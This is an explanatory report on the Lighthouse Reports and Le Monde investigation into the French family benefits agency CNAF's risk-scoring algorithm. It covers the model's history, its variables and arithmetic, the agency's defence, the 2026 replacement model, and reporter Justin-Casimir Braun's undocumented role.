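# The Lighthouse Reports and Le Monde investigation of the French family benefits agency's risk score, and Justin-Casimir Braun's part in it

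## The agency, its risk score and the people who investigated it

In December 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the French newspaper Le Monde published an analysis of the algorithm that France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), uses to choose which recipients to check. The algorithm gives every household that draws a benefit a risk score between 0 and 1, and a high score makes a visit from an inspector more likely. The reporters obtained the code of older versions and tested it on made-up households. They found that a low income, a disability benefit or a divorce raised the score. CNAF defends the method, which its opponents call discriminatory. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, leads a lawsuit over the score. According to its statement *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the claimants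 include 25 organisations.

Justin-Casimir Braun is a data reporter at Lighthouse. The known credits for the French investigation do not name him.

### What the agency does, and what a check involves

CNAF heads the family branch of the French social security system. Local offices, the caisses d'allocations familiales or CAFs, pay the benefits and carry out the checks. CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, told a committee of inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that there are 101 CAFs. They pay 13.8 million households a month, according to CNAF (2026). The CAFs pay family allowance to people at all income levels. They also pay housing aid, a top-up for people in low-paid work (the prime d'activité), the minimum income (revenu de solidarité active, or RSA) and the disability benefit for adults (AAH). Including partners and children, these households contain 32.3 million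 people, nearly half the population of France, and 13.5 million of them are children, according to the court application that the social workers' association ANAS has put online.

Many of these benefits depend on what people declare about their income, their work and whom they live with, all of which can change. When a CAF pays on the basis of an outdated or mistaken declaration, it creates an overpayment (*indu*). *Des chiffres et des droits* (Dubois, Paris and Weill, 2018), a sociological study of the checks, defines overpayments as money paid wrongly because of delays, errors or omissions, deliberate or not, by the recipient or the agency. The agency considers an overpayment fraud when it attributes it to intent.

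The CAFs look for overpayments in three ways. In an automated check, computers compare a declaration with the records of the tax office or the employment office. In a document check, the CAF asks the recipient for more paperwork. In an on-site check, a sworn inspector investigates the household's whole situation, usually at the recipient's home but sometimes in a CAF office. In its April 2026 press kit, CNAF counted 29.2 million checks in 2025, including 1.6 million document checks and 83,196 on-site checks. About 700 inspectors carried out the on-site checks, which made up fewer than three in every thousand checks.

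The risk score matters most for on-site investigations, a small and intrusive group of checks. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, the methodology behind the December 2023 series, attributes nearly seven in ten of these investigations to a high score. The agency was then carrying out more than 100,000 of them a year. Before scoring, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Family Branch of the French Welfare System* (2022), most began with a tip from the police or another public body, or because managers had decided to target a category of recipients that year, such as students or people on the RSA. Both routes still exist.

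Inspectors can see bank accounts and ask employers, energy suppliers and phone companies for data. According to Lighthouse, they are also allowed to turn up unannounced, question neighbours and count toothbrushes to work out how many people live in a home.

One article in the series, *Une mère isolée et précaire fragilisée par un contrôle ciblé* (Geiger, Pénicaud and Sé., 2023), describes an ordinary visit in detail. It follows a divorced mother in the south of France, called Juliette in the article. She lived on about 900 euros of benefits a month, including the RSA, while running a small house-clearance business. In late January 2023 she received a letter announcing an inspection, so she had some warning. She had to gather her family record book, her separation or divorce judgment, identity papers, her last tax notice and every bank statement since her RSA began.

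The inspector came on 14 February and went through the statements line by line in the kitchen. She stopped at about 1,500 euros that Juliette's brothers and sisters had sent between June and December 2022, which Juliette said had paid for trips to see their dying father. The statements also showed cheques worth about 400 euros from a 90-year-old woman she had cleaned for, small cash deposits from second-hand sales, and a birthday transfer of 150 euros. The inspector told Juliette that she should have declared all of it. In a letter dated the next day, the CAF demanded 2,864 euros, with no breakdown. Repayments then cut her monthly benefits to less than 400 euros, and in July the CAF rejected her appeal.

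Juliette's account of one visit shows how an inspection can harm a household even where nobody has established intent, but not how typical her treatment was. CAF letters never mention the score, and Juliette assumed that the office had drawn her name at random. The reporters later worked through the scoring questions with her and concluded that her score had been high enough to rank her near the top at her CAF.

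### From Bordeaux to the whole country

Scoring began as a local experiment. Dubois and colleagues, who interviewed staff at national bodies and in two CAFs, trace it to an accounting officer who had few ways to find fraud and might have to answer for cases the office could have detected. The officer came across data mining, a set of statistical methods that banks, insurers and phone companies already used to predict which customers would not pay. The CAF of the Gironde, the département around Bordeaux, began testing it in 2004.

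Data mining starts from files whose outcome is already known. Analysts search them for characteristics that tend to go with an irregularity, build a model from those correlations, and run it on everyone else's file. The model only estimates how likely an error is, so a person then has to investigate, whereas a comparison with tax records can find the error itself.

The Gironde's first models were trained on a national database of 3,000 fraudulent files, which analysts enlarged in 2006 and 2007. From 2009, CNAF instead drew 10,500 files at random from across the country each year, and sworn inspectors investigated every one. This was an improvement because a database of known frauds reflects what earlier inspectors already suspected, while a random survey also finds irregularities among people nobody was watching. The survey still supplied the training data for the later models.

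The models' target also changed from fraud to overpayment. La Quadrature quotes a former head of CNAF's anti-fraud department who told deputies in 2010 that the agency was testing models in seventeen organisations "based on the observation of undue payments and not on fraudulent undue payments". In public debate, people, including Lighthouse, have tended to speak of a fraud algorithm ever since. Several volunteer CAFs used scores to trigger checks in 2010, and the whole network did so in 2011.

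The Gironde trials began three years before Nicolas Sarkozy's presidency, which ran from 2007 to 2012. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* links the spread of the system to growing alarm about benefit fraud in the late 2000s, when Sarkozy vowed to "punish fraudsters". Dubois and colleagues single out his speech in Bordeaux on 15 November 2011 as a striking example of the same campaign, but volunteer CAFs had by then been using scores for a year.

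The sociologists describe pressure from several directions over a longer period. A 1996 reform led to multi-year agreements between the state and the agency, and the one for 2001–2004 already called for an analysis of the risks in recipients' declarations. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, has certified the agency's accounts since 2006 and pressed it to use data mining. An interministerial anti-fraud unit, set up in 2008, also promoted the technique. On this evidence, the political campaign helped turn an existing local tool into a national one. The data protection authority, the CNIL, approved the project in 2010 and, according to La Quadrature, recommended little beyond encrypting the database.

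### The versions of the model

CNAF has replaced the model several times, and the published dates differ. Lighthouse lists one model for 2010–2014, another for 2014–2020 and a third in national use since 2020. La Quadrature du Net's campaign page *CAF*, which offers the code of the first two for download, dates the second to 2014–2018. Papers in the later court case refer to a "2018 model" that remained in use until January 2026, when CNAF introduced its successor, DMDE 2026, and promised more transparency in a press kit.

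| Model | Dates in Lighthouse's account | Dates elsewhere | Code disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010–2014 | 2010–2014 (La Quadrature) | In full |
| Second | 2014–2020 | 2014–2018 (La Quadrature) | In full |
| Third | From 2020 | "2018 model", until January 2026 (court papers) | With most variable names hidden |
| DMDE 2026 | Later than the investigation | From January 2026 (CNAF) | Published by CNAF |

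The most likely explanation for the different dates is that CNAF built the third model in 2018 and took until 2020 to bring it into use everywhere, but neither Lighthouse nor La Quadrature says so. Whichever date is right, CNAF had already retired both of the models whose full code it handed over before the reporters could test them.

### How the code came out

The agency had never hidden that it used data mining. *How French welfare services are creating 'robo-debt'*, an article from the German digital rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, cites a page that the welfare office put online in September 2020. The page mentions a statistical model for targeting risky cases and presents checks as a benefit to recipients. But outsiders lacked the list of the model's characteristics and the weight of each.

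Lighthouse first sent CNAF a freedom-of-information request in 2021, prepared with Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch. CNAF sent the source code but blacked out the names of the variables, so Lighthouse couldn't use it to work out who scores high. Lighthouse appealed and lost, then paused its work on France and investigated similar systems in other countries.

In 2022 two French collectives, Stop Contrôles and Changer de Cap, alerted La Quadrature to the algorithm. That October the association published a first description, pieced together from the CNIL's opinion, the sociologist Vincent Dubois's book on welfare checks, an article about the CAFs' data mining and official reports. The association could name several factors that raised the score, including low income, unstable work and single parenthood, but could not say how much each one counted. In 2023 a deputy of the Assemblée nationale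 asked the government for the code in intelligible form and a complete list of the variables.

La Quadrature and Changer de Cap then won their case at the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs (CADA), which hears disputes over access to public documents. CADA found that CNAF should release the source code of earlier versions, but not of the one then in use. Lighthouse dates this success to late 2022 in its methodology, but to "earlier this year" on its investigation page from December 2023.

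In June 2023 Le Monde made its own request, and this time CNAF sent the complete code of the 2010–2014 and 2014–2020 models. For the model then in use, CNAF again replaced most variable names with labels such as "variable_1", but ten names remained legible, and Lighthouse could not tell whether the agency had meant to leave them in. Le Monde also obtained a training manual for that model, and CNAF supplied summary statistics on the investigations it had started.

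La Quadrature, which had received unredacted code separately, published its analysis first, on 27 November 2023. The joint series followed in December, after six months of work by Lighthouse and Le Monde's data and fact-checking desk, Les Décodeurs. Lighthouse describes the series as having three parts in one place and four in another. One story explained the technology, another followed people who had been through checks, and another told the history of the system and included concerns from Daniel Lenoir, a former CNAF director, among others. La Quadrature and the reporters worked from much of the same code, so matching results help confirm the arithmetic in both analyses but add no evidence about how the model in use at the time behaved.

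### The reporting team and Justin-Casimir Braun

The French work was part of a longer project. Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines* lists seven investigations, most of them into welfare algorithms, including cases in Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands. Gabriel Geiger led the wider European investigation, according to a Pulitzer Center text on the 1619 Education site. His Lighthouse Reports staff page, *Gabriel Geiger*, lists the French story among his work. He shares the byline of the article about Juliette with Soizic Pénicaud, also writing for Lighthouse, and Adrien Sénécat of Le Monde (credited as "A. Sé.").

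Braun's connection to the investigation is much weaker. His Lighthouse Reports staff page, *Justin Casimir Braun*, describes him as a data reporter who works on the effects of automated systems and artificial intelligence on society. It adds that he studied international relations at Stanford, worked with AlgorithmWatch, and documented human rights violations against migrants on the Balkan route with grassroots groups. The Pulitzer Center's *Justin-Casimir Braun* gives almost the same biography and does not mention France.

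Lighthouse's own publications on the French algorithm also don't establish what part Braun had in the investigation. The methodology uses "we" for both newsrooms, and its text doesn't credit any individual with the analysis. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodologies Archive*, a feed of such documents, lists Braun as the poster of two others, a study of QAnon posts on Telegram from June 2024 and one of immigration arrests in Tennessee from February 2026. The archive's oldest entry dates from April 2024, after the French methodology was published. An entry under Braun's name would be weak evidence of authorship anyway, since a single colleague posted most of the others.

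Braun does seem to have worked on an earlier case in the series. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) covers Rotterdam. The city gave the reporters its code and the trained model, and they found discrimination by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. In a podcast listed on Podchaser, "Justin and Gabriel", whose surnames are not given, discuss how they gained access to one such model and analysed it. That would fit Braun and Geiger's having worked on the Rotterdam case.

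None of this is a credit for Braun on the French investigation. Despite the overlap with AlgorithmWatch, where Kayser-Bril worked when he helped with the 2021 request, nothing ties Braun to that request. He may well have contributed, since other articles in the Le Monde series may credit more people, but his part in the French work is so far undocumented. The findings are the joint work of Lighthouse and Le Monde.

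## What the reporters found when they ran the code

Lighthouse Reports and Le Monde focused on the 2014–2020 model, the newest one whose variables they could read. Its arithmetic is simple enough to redo by hand, and doing so helps separate the firm findings from the less certain ones.

### From a household's file to a score

CNAF's statisticians split the files from the yearly random survey into a target group, with the kind of overpayment they wanted to predict, and a control group without it, then looked for differences between the two. For the model built in 2018, they searched 4,360 variables per recipient and kept 41, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), the claimants' submission to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

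The 2014–2020 model is a little smaller. Lighthouse counts 33 variables, which together can take more than 100 values. La Quadrature counts 35 and says CNAF withheld three of them from the copy it released to the group, but Lighthouse describes the reporters' copy as complete. Subtracting the three withheld variables from 35 leaves 32, not 33, and neither organisation explains the difference.

Lighthouse and CNAF also disagree about what the model was trained to detect. Lighthouse says it was monthly overpayments of €600 or more over at least six months, or at least €3,600 in all. This is almost certainly a misreading. CNAF's description, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), defines the target as a total of at least €600 over at least six months, and puts the monthly average at €100. A family can reach €100 a month by forgetting to declare a small regular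 income, so the model was built to detect fairly ordinary mistakes. CNAF set the six-month minimum to exclude overpayments that would have been corrected without a check.

These definitions and the training manual that Le Monde obtained belong to the 2018 model. La Quadrature du Net points out that CNAF also trained the 2014–2020 model on overpayments, but none of these sources gives that model's exact threshold.

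Once CNAF had chosen the variables, it gave each possible value a coefficient, or weight, between −0.81 and +0.89. The program adds up a household's coefficients to get a raw score, *s*, which can lie anywhere from −12.89 to 9.83. It then converts the raw score into the risk score:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

This function, the sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A raw score of 0 gives a risk score of 0.50, and adding the largest coefficient in the model, +0.89, raises the risk score to 0.71. A household with a risk score of 0.05 has a raw score of about −2.94, and the same coefficient raises that only to −2.05, which gives a risk score of about 0.11. A trait therefore changes the risk score most for households already near the middle of the curve, and a family at the bottom can go through a divorce without coming close to being checked.

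### What raised and lowered the score

La Quadrature gives several of the weights as odds ratios. An odds ratio is *e* raised to the power of the coefficient. It multiplies the odds of an overpayment, which are the probability of an overpayment divided by the probability of none. The odds ratios in the table come from La Quadrature's reading of the 2014 code, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

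| Characteristic | Odds ratio | Added to the raw score | A risk score of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the AAH and declares income quarterly | 1.90 | +0.64 | 0.66 |
| Widowed, divorced or separated in the last 18 months | 1.85 | +0.62 | 0.65 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.55 | +0.44 | 0.61 |
| Spouse over 60 | 1.37 | +0.31 | 0.58 |
| Two changes of family situation in the last 18 months | 1.31 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
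| Recipient under 34 | 1.13 | +0.12 | 0.53 |
| Child aged 12 to 18 in the household | 1.10 | +0.10 | 0.52 |

The disability variable applies only to AAH recipients who declare their income every quarter. These are the recipients who also have a salaried job, so the code penalises disabled people who work. If two employees match on every other variable, the one who receives the AAH gets a higher risk score.

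La Quadrature's list of the factors that raised the score most in the two older models includes low income, unstable income, a high share of income spent on housing, more than thirteen months on the RSA, a year without paid work and frequent moves. Lighthouse also found that low disposable income and receiving benefits for low-income households raised the score, while a high income cut it sharply. More than half of the 33 variables concern a household's demographics and finances, and the rest record its dealings with CNAF and its changes of address.

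Age, the ages of the children, a recent divorce and the AAH are all variables in the code. It is less clear whether single parenthood is one. Lighthouse Reports' summary of the investigation lists single parents among the people the algorithm targets, but La Quadrature's legal argument relies on other variables that stand in for single parenthood. A parent who has just separated gets the divorce coefficient, and often the ones for low income and high rent too. If the divorce coefficient covers only the last 18 months, as La Quadrature reads it, someone who has raised children alone for ten years would not get it, though the financial variables may still raise their score.

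Any effect on women is even more indirect. La Quadrature identifies no variable for sex and bases its argument on the fact that women head 95% of the single-parent households on benefits. The court must decide whether any of this is unlawful.

### Profiles and cutoffs

A household's score depends on all the variables together, so a list of coefficients doesn't show which households score near the top. The reporters therefore built profiles by fixing a few traits and letting all the other variables vary, then calculated each profile's lowest, highest and average score. Their "struggling parent", for instance, had children and an income of €577 to €942 per household member.

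A family with a stable income had an average risk score of 0.33, while a person who worked and received a disability benefit averaged 0.66. La Quadrature cites the same 0.66 for another of the reporters' profiles, a low-income parent who had divorced in the last 18 months.

The reporters compared these averages with an approximate cutoff of 0.6. Each CAF carries out its own checks, so the score that leads to one presumably varies from place to place. Lighthouse chose 0.6 because 89% of flagged recipients scored at or above it, according to CNAF's statistics. That doesn't mean that most people above 0.6 get checked. Going by the figures in La Quadrature's application, the CAFs made about 254,000 score-based checks in 2021, equal to roughly 2% of the households on their books. How many households scored above 0.6 that year is unknown. The cutoff and the profile scores may well come from different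 models, because the statistics on investigations that CNAF gave the reporters concerned the model in use since 2020.

The family with a stable income would pass 0.6 only if nearly every other variable took an unfavourable value. Lighthouse therefore concludes that the better-off can hardly ever score high enough to be investigated, which accurately describes the code. Its summary also makes the stronger claim that in practice the model "only flags the most vulnerable", but tests on invented profiles can't show who was actually flagged. A well-off family can still get a visit after a tip-off.

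The reporters also found that small differences could push a household over the cutoff. One odd example is the number of months since the recipient last emailed CNAF. An email less than two months ago lowers the score, one sent three to four months ago raises it, and at five months the score drops again. In Lighthouse's example, a household scoring 0.52 would not be flagged, but it could be if the recipient had last emailed three or four months ago. The change would have to add at least 0.33 to the raw score, which is more than having a spouse over 60 adds.

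This zigzag is possible because CNAF had divided time into bands, and logistic regression does not require the coefficients of neighbouring bands to rise or fall in order. The pattern may reflect something real about when people write to their CAF, or it may be noise from a band with few households. Lighthouse could not find out how CNAF had chosen the bands' limits. CNAF excluded all data on recipients' contacts with their CAF from the 2026 model.

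### Juliette's score

The series applied the same arithmetic to a real person, Juliette, the divorced mother from whom the CAF demanded €2,864. From her answers to the scoring questions, Geiger and colleagues list some of the traits that counted against her:

- She was separated and lived with a child aged between 12 and 18.
- She had been registered with the CAF for more than five years.
- She moved in and out of work.
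- Her resources were below €942 a month per consumption unit (a weighted count of the people in a household).
- Her rent took more than 35% of her resources.

Nothing on this list refers to the family help and small earnings that the inspector later found in her bank statements. The score flagged a type of household, and the inspector then looked for an error in her case. If the debt had built up over at least six months, the check succeeded by CNAF's own standard, since €2,864 is well above €600. If the target had really been €600 a month, her case would have fallen short of it.

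The available code does not support the article's claim that Juliette's score in early 2023 put her near the top at her CAF. The model in use in 2023 was built in 2018, and the reporters could read only ten of its variable names. They could calculate an exact score only with the retired models, and that score would show how CNAF would have rated someone like Juliette before 2020.

How far that carries over to 2023 depends on how much the models had in common. CNAF withheld variables of the 2014 version from La Quadrature, saying they might "still be present in the model in force", which suggests some continuity. It also told CADA, the document-access commission, that the newer model used recipients' family, professional and financial situations and where they lived, which covers most of what counted against Juliette. But CNAF built the 2018 model on new data, from October 2015 to March 2017,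 so the weights will have changed even where the variables stayed the same.

It is doubtful that her divorce counted heavily toward her score, even under the old code. She had been divorced for five years by the time of the inspection, and La Quadrature reads the heavy divorce coefficient as covering only the last 18 months.

Still, the score probably led to Juliette's inspection. High scores triggered nearly 70% of home checks at the time, so this was the likely explanation even before she was asked any questions, and her answers fit it. Confirming that her score was high would require obtaining it, which, according to Lighthouse Reports, recipients can do only through a formal request under European data protection law. The article about Juliette mentions no such request. Outsiders also can't rerun her case on the right model. In January 2026, CNAF was still arguing before the Conseil d'État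 that that model's code should stay secret, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026).

### How far the profile averages can be trusted

The weakest part of the method is the way the reporters calculated their averages. For each profile they took the lowest possible raw score, *a*, and the highest, *b*, and then the mean height of the sigmoid between those two points:

average risk = [ln(1 + e^b) − ln(1 + e^a)] / (b − a)

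The formula treats every raw score between *a* and *b* as equally likely, but most real households fall near the middle. To reach either end, a household needs the most extreme value on every variable at once, which hardly any have.

Averaging in this way moves low results up and high results down towards 0.50, and the effect can be large. Over the model's whole range, from −12.89 to 9.83, the formula gives an average risk of 0.43, but a household at the midpoint, −1.53, has a risk score of only 0.18. If most households are near the middle of their profile's range, the real contrast between the stable family and the disabled worker was wider than 0.33 against 0.66.

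Lighthouse says that correlations between traits could work in the opposite direction. The reporters had no data on which traits occur together. A parent with a teenager, for example, is usually over 34. The teenager raises the score and the parent's age lowers it, and by La Quadrature's odds ratios (1.10 and 1.13) the two effects nearly cancel out. A profile that fixes one trait and lets the other vary freely therefore includes many combinations that are rare in real families.

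La Quadrature avoided the averaging problem by simulating particular households on the 2014 code, although it had to assume some of their details. Its five scores ranged from 0.083 to 0.574, so even the highest was just under the reporters' cutoff. The profile averages are therefore a reasonable guide to which kinds of household scored higher than others, but they don't reliably show how many households exceeded the cutoff.

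Records of actual checks are a better test of that. CNAF's published analysis of its 2015 investigations, cited by Lighthouse, found that single-parent families were checked more than twice as often as their share of recipients would suggest. This fits the code, but the score was not the only cause. According to figures from Dubois and colleagues, which La Quadrature reproduces, single parents were over-represented in on-site checks by 16.4 percentage points in 2006, before any national scoring. The gap was 18.1 points in 2010 and 29.2 in 2014, growing much faster once the whole network was using scores.

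### What the checks turned up

CNAF also gave the reporters overall results for the more than 700,000 checks that the model had started since 2019. In 35% of them the household had to repay money, and in 17% CNAF owed the recipient money. Repayments came to about €604 million, or €821 per check, according to Lighthouse. Households that had to repay owed roughly €2,300 on average, so Juliette's bill was not unusual.

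For comparison, Lighthouse cites a CNAF document on the random surveys of 2016 and 2017, in which about 15% of investigations found that the recipient owed money. The score therefore appears to have more than doubled the chance of finding an overpayment.

The two figures come from different years, though, and reforms to the top-up for low-paid workers in 2019 and to housing aid in 2021 changed the rules in between. The checks also differ, because sworn inspectors investigate every file in the random survey, while most score-based checks are only requests for documents. In 2019, according to La Quadrature, inspectors found an overpayment in 60.2% of the score-triggered on-site checks, but CAF staff found one in only 26% of the document checks. The 35% figure combines both kinds of check, and on-site checks alone would compare far better with the random survey.

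The 15% may not count every overpayment either. In its random surveys of 2022 and 2023, CNAF found that 18% of files had an overpayment of at least €600 lasting six months or more, even without counting smaller ones. Either overpayments had become more common since 2017 or the older figure also covers only the larger ones. The score clearly did better than chance, but these numbers don't show by how much.

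Lighthouse had no results broken down by group, so it could not test whether the model worked equally well for everyone, or whether the people it flagged most often really made more mistakes. Older figures give a partial answer. In 2014, home checks found overpayments among 45.6% of couples with children and 33.1% of single mothers, according to work by the sociologist Vincent Dubois that La Quadrature cites. One would expect this pattern if the CAFs were sending inspectors to single mothers on weaker grounds. But the figures cover all home checks, including those that began with a tip-off, and don't reflect the size of the overpayments.

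## How the agency and the government defend the score

CNAF does not deny that poor and unsettled households get high scores. It argues that the benefit rules require the most from people whose income and family life change often. It says these people make the most expensive mistakes, so any search for mistakes will lead to them.

In December 2023 the agency made this case only in outline. Lighthouse Reports and Le Monde had sent it detailed questions about particular variables and asked for fuller statistics on recipients. CNAF replied with a general statement that did not answer the questions. It said the model was meant to sort files by "degree of complexity", not to produce a risk score. It said the variables were statistically justified, but gave no evidence, and that it used them "without discriminatory intent". It also pointed out that some checks lead to payments to the recipient.

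In an interview with Le Monde, CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias or discrimination. CNAF said a team of sociologists, data scientists and policy specialists was examining the scoring and would publish conclusions in 2024. "We have nothing to be ashamed of in what we do," Grivel wrote in an internal message that month, according to The Connexion's *Benefit controls in France*.

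### The argument from complicated rules

Grivel gave his fullest defence on 25 January 2024, before members of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, who were studying single-parent families. He called the algorithm a "statistical mirror" that had nothing to do with Big Brother. He explained that family allowance is simple and CAFs learn of births automatically, whereas the RSA requires a new declaration of income every three months and recipients make errors in 60% of cases. He said the algorithm would pick out very different people if family allowance were the complicated benefit and the main one.

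He applied the same reasoning to the groups in the reporters' findings. He said the disability variable concerned AAH recipients who work, because they have to make complicated declarations. Single parents benefit from more generous rules, so the same mistake costs more, and several benefits are higher for people living alone, so the CAFs have a reason to check that they do. He answered the charge of hunting the poor by saying that people with no income at all cause few overpayments. He also presented early detection as a service, because a family that receives €600 a month instead of €450 for eighteen months ends up owing €2,700.

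CNAF's random surveys, which the score cannot have skewed, support much of this. According to the explanatory note on the CAF website, the 2022 and 2023 surveys found the kind of overpayment the model is designed to detect in 15% of households with no income, 26% of those earning up to 0.4 times the minimum wage, and 4% of those earning at least twice it.

For single parents it was 31%, against 18% for all recipients, according to minutes of a working group, CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025). This is better evidence of their underlying risk than the 2014 home checks, whose results depended on whom the CAFs had chosen to visit. It doesn't settle whether the score treats single parents proportionately, since they made up 27% of households with such overpayments but 49% of the top 1% of scores under the 2018 model.

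### Who decides, and who gets money back

CNAF insists that a person decides on each check. It calculates a score for every recipient each month and gives inspectors a list with the highest scores first. Inspectors also use other information and plan their home visits to save travel, so they can skip names on the list. As evidence, the working group noted that after twelve months, CAFs had still not checked 37% of the files that scored 0.9 or more under the 2018 model.

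That evidence is weaker than it looks, because CAFs had to wait at least 12 or 18 months between score-based checks of the same household, so some of those files may have been ineligible for another check. An inspector still has to establish whether there is an overpayment, but the minutes also record that CAFs check almost all of the 1% of files with the highest scores.

Grivel told the senators that CNAF owed the recipient money in 31% of cases and had overpaid in two thirds. CNAF had given the reporters figures of 17% and 35%. The two sets nearly match if Grivel was counting only checks that found an error, since CNAF's earlier figures add up to 52%, and 17 is about a third of 52.

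The share of corrections owed to recipients varies greatly by type of check. In CNAF's press kit *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026), payments to recipients make up €408.9 million of the €1.68 billion in corrections for 2025, or 24%. Almost half of that money came from automated checks. On-site checks found €420 million in overpayments and €56.7 million owed to recipients, which is about 12% of the two combined. CNAF's defence is therefore weakest for home visits, where the score matters most.

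The agency trains the model only on overpayments because it estimates that 60% of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments.

### Ministers' answers

The government had defended the tool before the series appeared. In February 2023, the deputy Aurélien Saintoul asked for the code and the variables in a written question, *Contrôle des ayants droits de la CNAF à partir de leurs données*. He also asked whether the minister could guarantee that the system did not discriminate socially or ethnically.

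The solidarity ministry replied on 17 October 2023. It argued that the CAFs pay out more than €95 billion a year, partly on the basis of declarations, and have to verify them. It said four million checks in 2021 had found 740,000 overpayments, 43,000 of them fraudulent, and 351,000 cases in which the CAF owed money. It also said that the algorithms used only data the CAFs already held, that a high score had no automatic consequence, and that recipients who cooperated and whose files were in order would lose nothing.

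The ministry named broad categories of data, such as family situation and residence, but listed no variables and gave no direct guarantee against discrimination. It said the code was kept secret because fraudsters could otherwise learn to get around the checks. CNAF weakened that argument in January 2026 by publishing the code of a model in current use, although it was still fighting in court to keep the 2018 code secret.

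Fadila Khattabi, the minister delegate for disabled people, answered for the government after the series came out. She was responding to the green deputy Sophie Taillé-Polian, who had accused CNAF of hunting the poor. The official gazette published the exchange on 7 December 2023 as the Assemblée nationale's question 1418, *Contrôles des caisses d'allocations familiales*. Khattabi denied that the CAFs used algorithms to watch recipients and said they used them to identify files at risk of error that could cause recipients trouble later. CNAF does score every recipient, so her denial concerns the purpose of the scoring.

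Khattabi added that CAFs pay more benefits to people who are poor or in difficulty, so it was logical to find more of them among the risky files. That explains why inspectors meet more poor people than rich ones, but not why single parents in 2015 received more than double the checks that their share of recipients would suggest. Explaining that disparity requires Grivel's argument about complicated rules.

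### The ethics committee and the new model

CNAF's ethics committee on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence first met in March 2025. It brings together outside experts, CNAF board members and staff, and associations that represent recipients. One member, Jean-Claude Boual, comes from Changer de Cap, which had helped force CNAF to release the older code. An ethics charter commits CNAF to transparency, data security and respect for recipients' privacy, among other things.

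The October 2025 minutes of the ethics committee, CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), report that in tests the new model found large overpayments more often than the 2018 model, and that the average sum was higher. Committee members noticed that the two models picked out much the same groups. CNAF agreed, and suggested that the benefit system itself had not fundamentally changed. Asked about indirect discrimination against single parents, it replied that the variables follow the rules of each benefit rather than social categories. A month later, the working group noted that CNAF was responsible for proving its models were not discriminatory.

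On 15 January 2026 CNAF published DMDE 2026 with its source code. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents this as the first time the agency had put such code online. The model is still a logistic regression with the same target as the 2018 one. CNAF trained it on 12,000 files from two years of random surveys, covering October 2021 to March 2023. It fixed the weights for several years so that the results of score-based checks cannot feed back into the model.

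A reform complicates the design. Since March 2025, quarterly declarations for the RSA and the prime d'activité have come prefilled with income data from employers and social protection bodies. Checks normally look back 24 months, so CNAF built one sub-model for months before prefilling and another for months after it, and weights them by time:

score = (months before × model 1 + months after × model 2) / 24

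For newer recipients, CNAF divides by the number of months on file. A household with a full 24 months on file at the start of January 2026 has 14 from before the reform and 10 from after. If model 1 gives it 0.60 and model 2 gives it 0.30, its final score is 0.475. Model 1 will stop counting toward the score in March 2027. CNAF had no post-reform surveys to train model 2 on, so it used the employers' data to estimate which mistakes prefilling would remove.

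### What CNAF kept, dropped and added

CNAF used a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. It excluded gender and address because no rule could explain the link. It also excluded nationality because the subject is so sensitive, even though different rules apply to foreigners. It removed past checks and almost all data on recipients' behaviour as well. It kept children's ages, and it considers economic variables unavoidable because so many benefits depend on income.

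Disability benefits, the variable Grivel had defended in 2024, passed this test. CNAF dropped them at the statistical stage because they did not help enough with prediction, not because it had judged the variable unfair. This account contradicts CNAF's claim elsewhere in the note that it excluded every variable matching a discrimination criterion from the start, apart from economic ones. Neither sub-model includes a recent separation or the recipient's own age, both of which were in the 2014 code.

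The table gives one value for each variable in the new model. An odds ratio above 1 raises the score relative to the reference group for that variable.

| Characteristic | Before prefilling (model 1) | After prefilling (model 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
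| Prime d'activité above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Student keeps subsidised housing over the summer | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Monthly declarations for childcare aid | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement in 24 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Child who is a student | 1.5 | Dropped |
| Family allowance above €525 a month | 0.8 | Dropped |
| Family supplement above €195 a month | 1.6 | Dropped |
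| RSA above €560 a month | 1.8 | Dropped |
| Income disregarded or reduced in the benefit calculation in the last 12 months | 1.2 | Dropped |
| Maintenance entry in quarterly declarations | 1.9 | Dropped |
| Change in self-employment | 1.8 | Dropped |
| RSA support plan | 0.9 | Dropped |
| Self-employed work | Not used | 1.8 |
| Repeated, unverified downward corrections of prefilled income | Not used | 2.9 |

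The maintenance variable has the same odds ratio, 1.9, whether or not the recipient declares receiving maintenance. It applies to all households except the 45% that CNAF labels "not concerned". The variable probably separates people who file quarterly declarations from those who don't, and has little to do with maintenance itself.

The last variable is CNAF's one exception to its ban on behavioural data. It applies when a recipient has lowered the prefilled income in at least two declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and the specialist unit has not examined the corrections. CNAF says this multiplies the score by 2.9, but the factor applies to the odds, so a score of 0.18 rises to about 0.39, not 0.52.

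CNAF looked for indirect discrimination before launching the model. It concluded that a legitimate aim justified the variables and that limited staff made the scoring necessary, but in the note it gave no figures for particular groups. La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants had already submitted an internal CNAF study covering both models to the Conseil d'État in December 2025.

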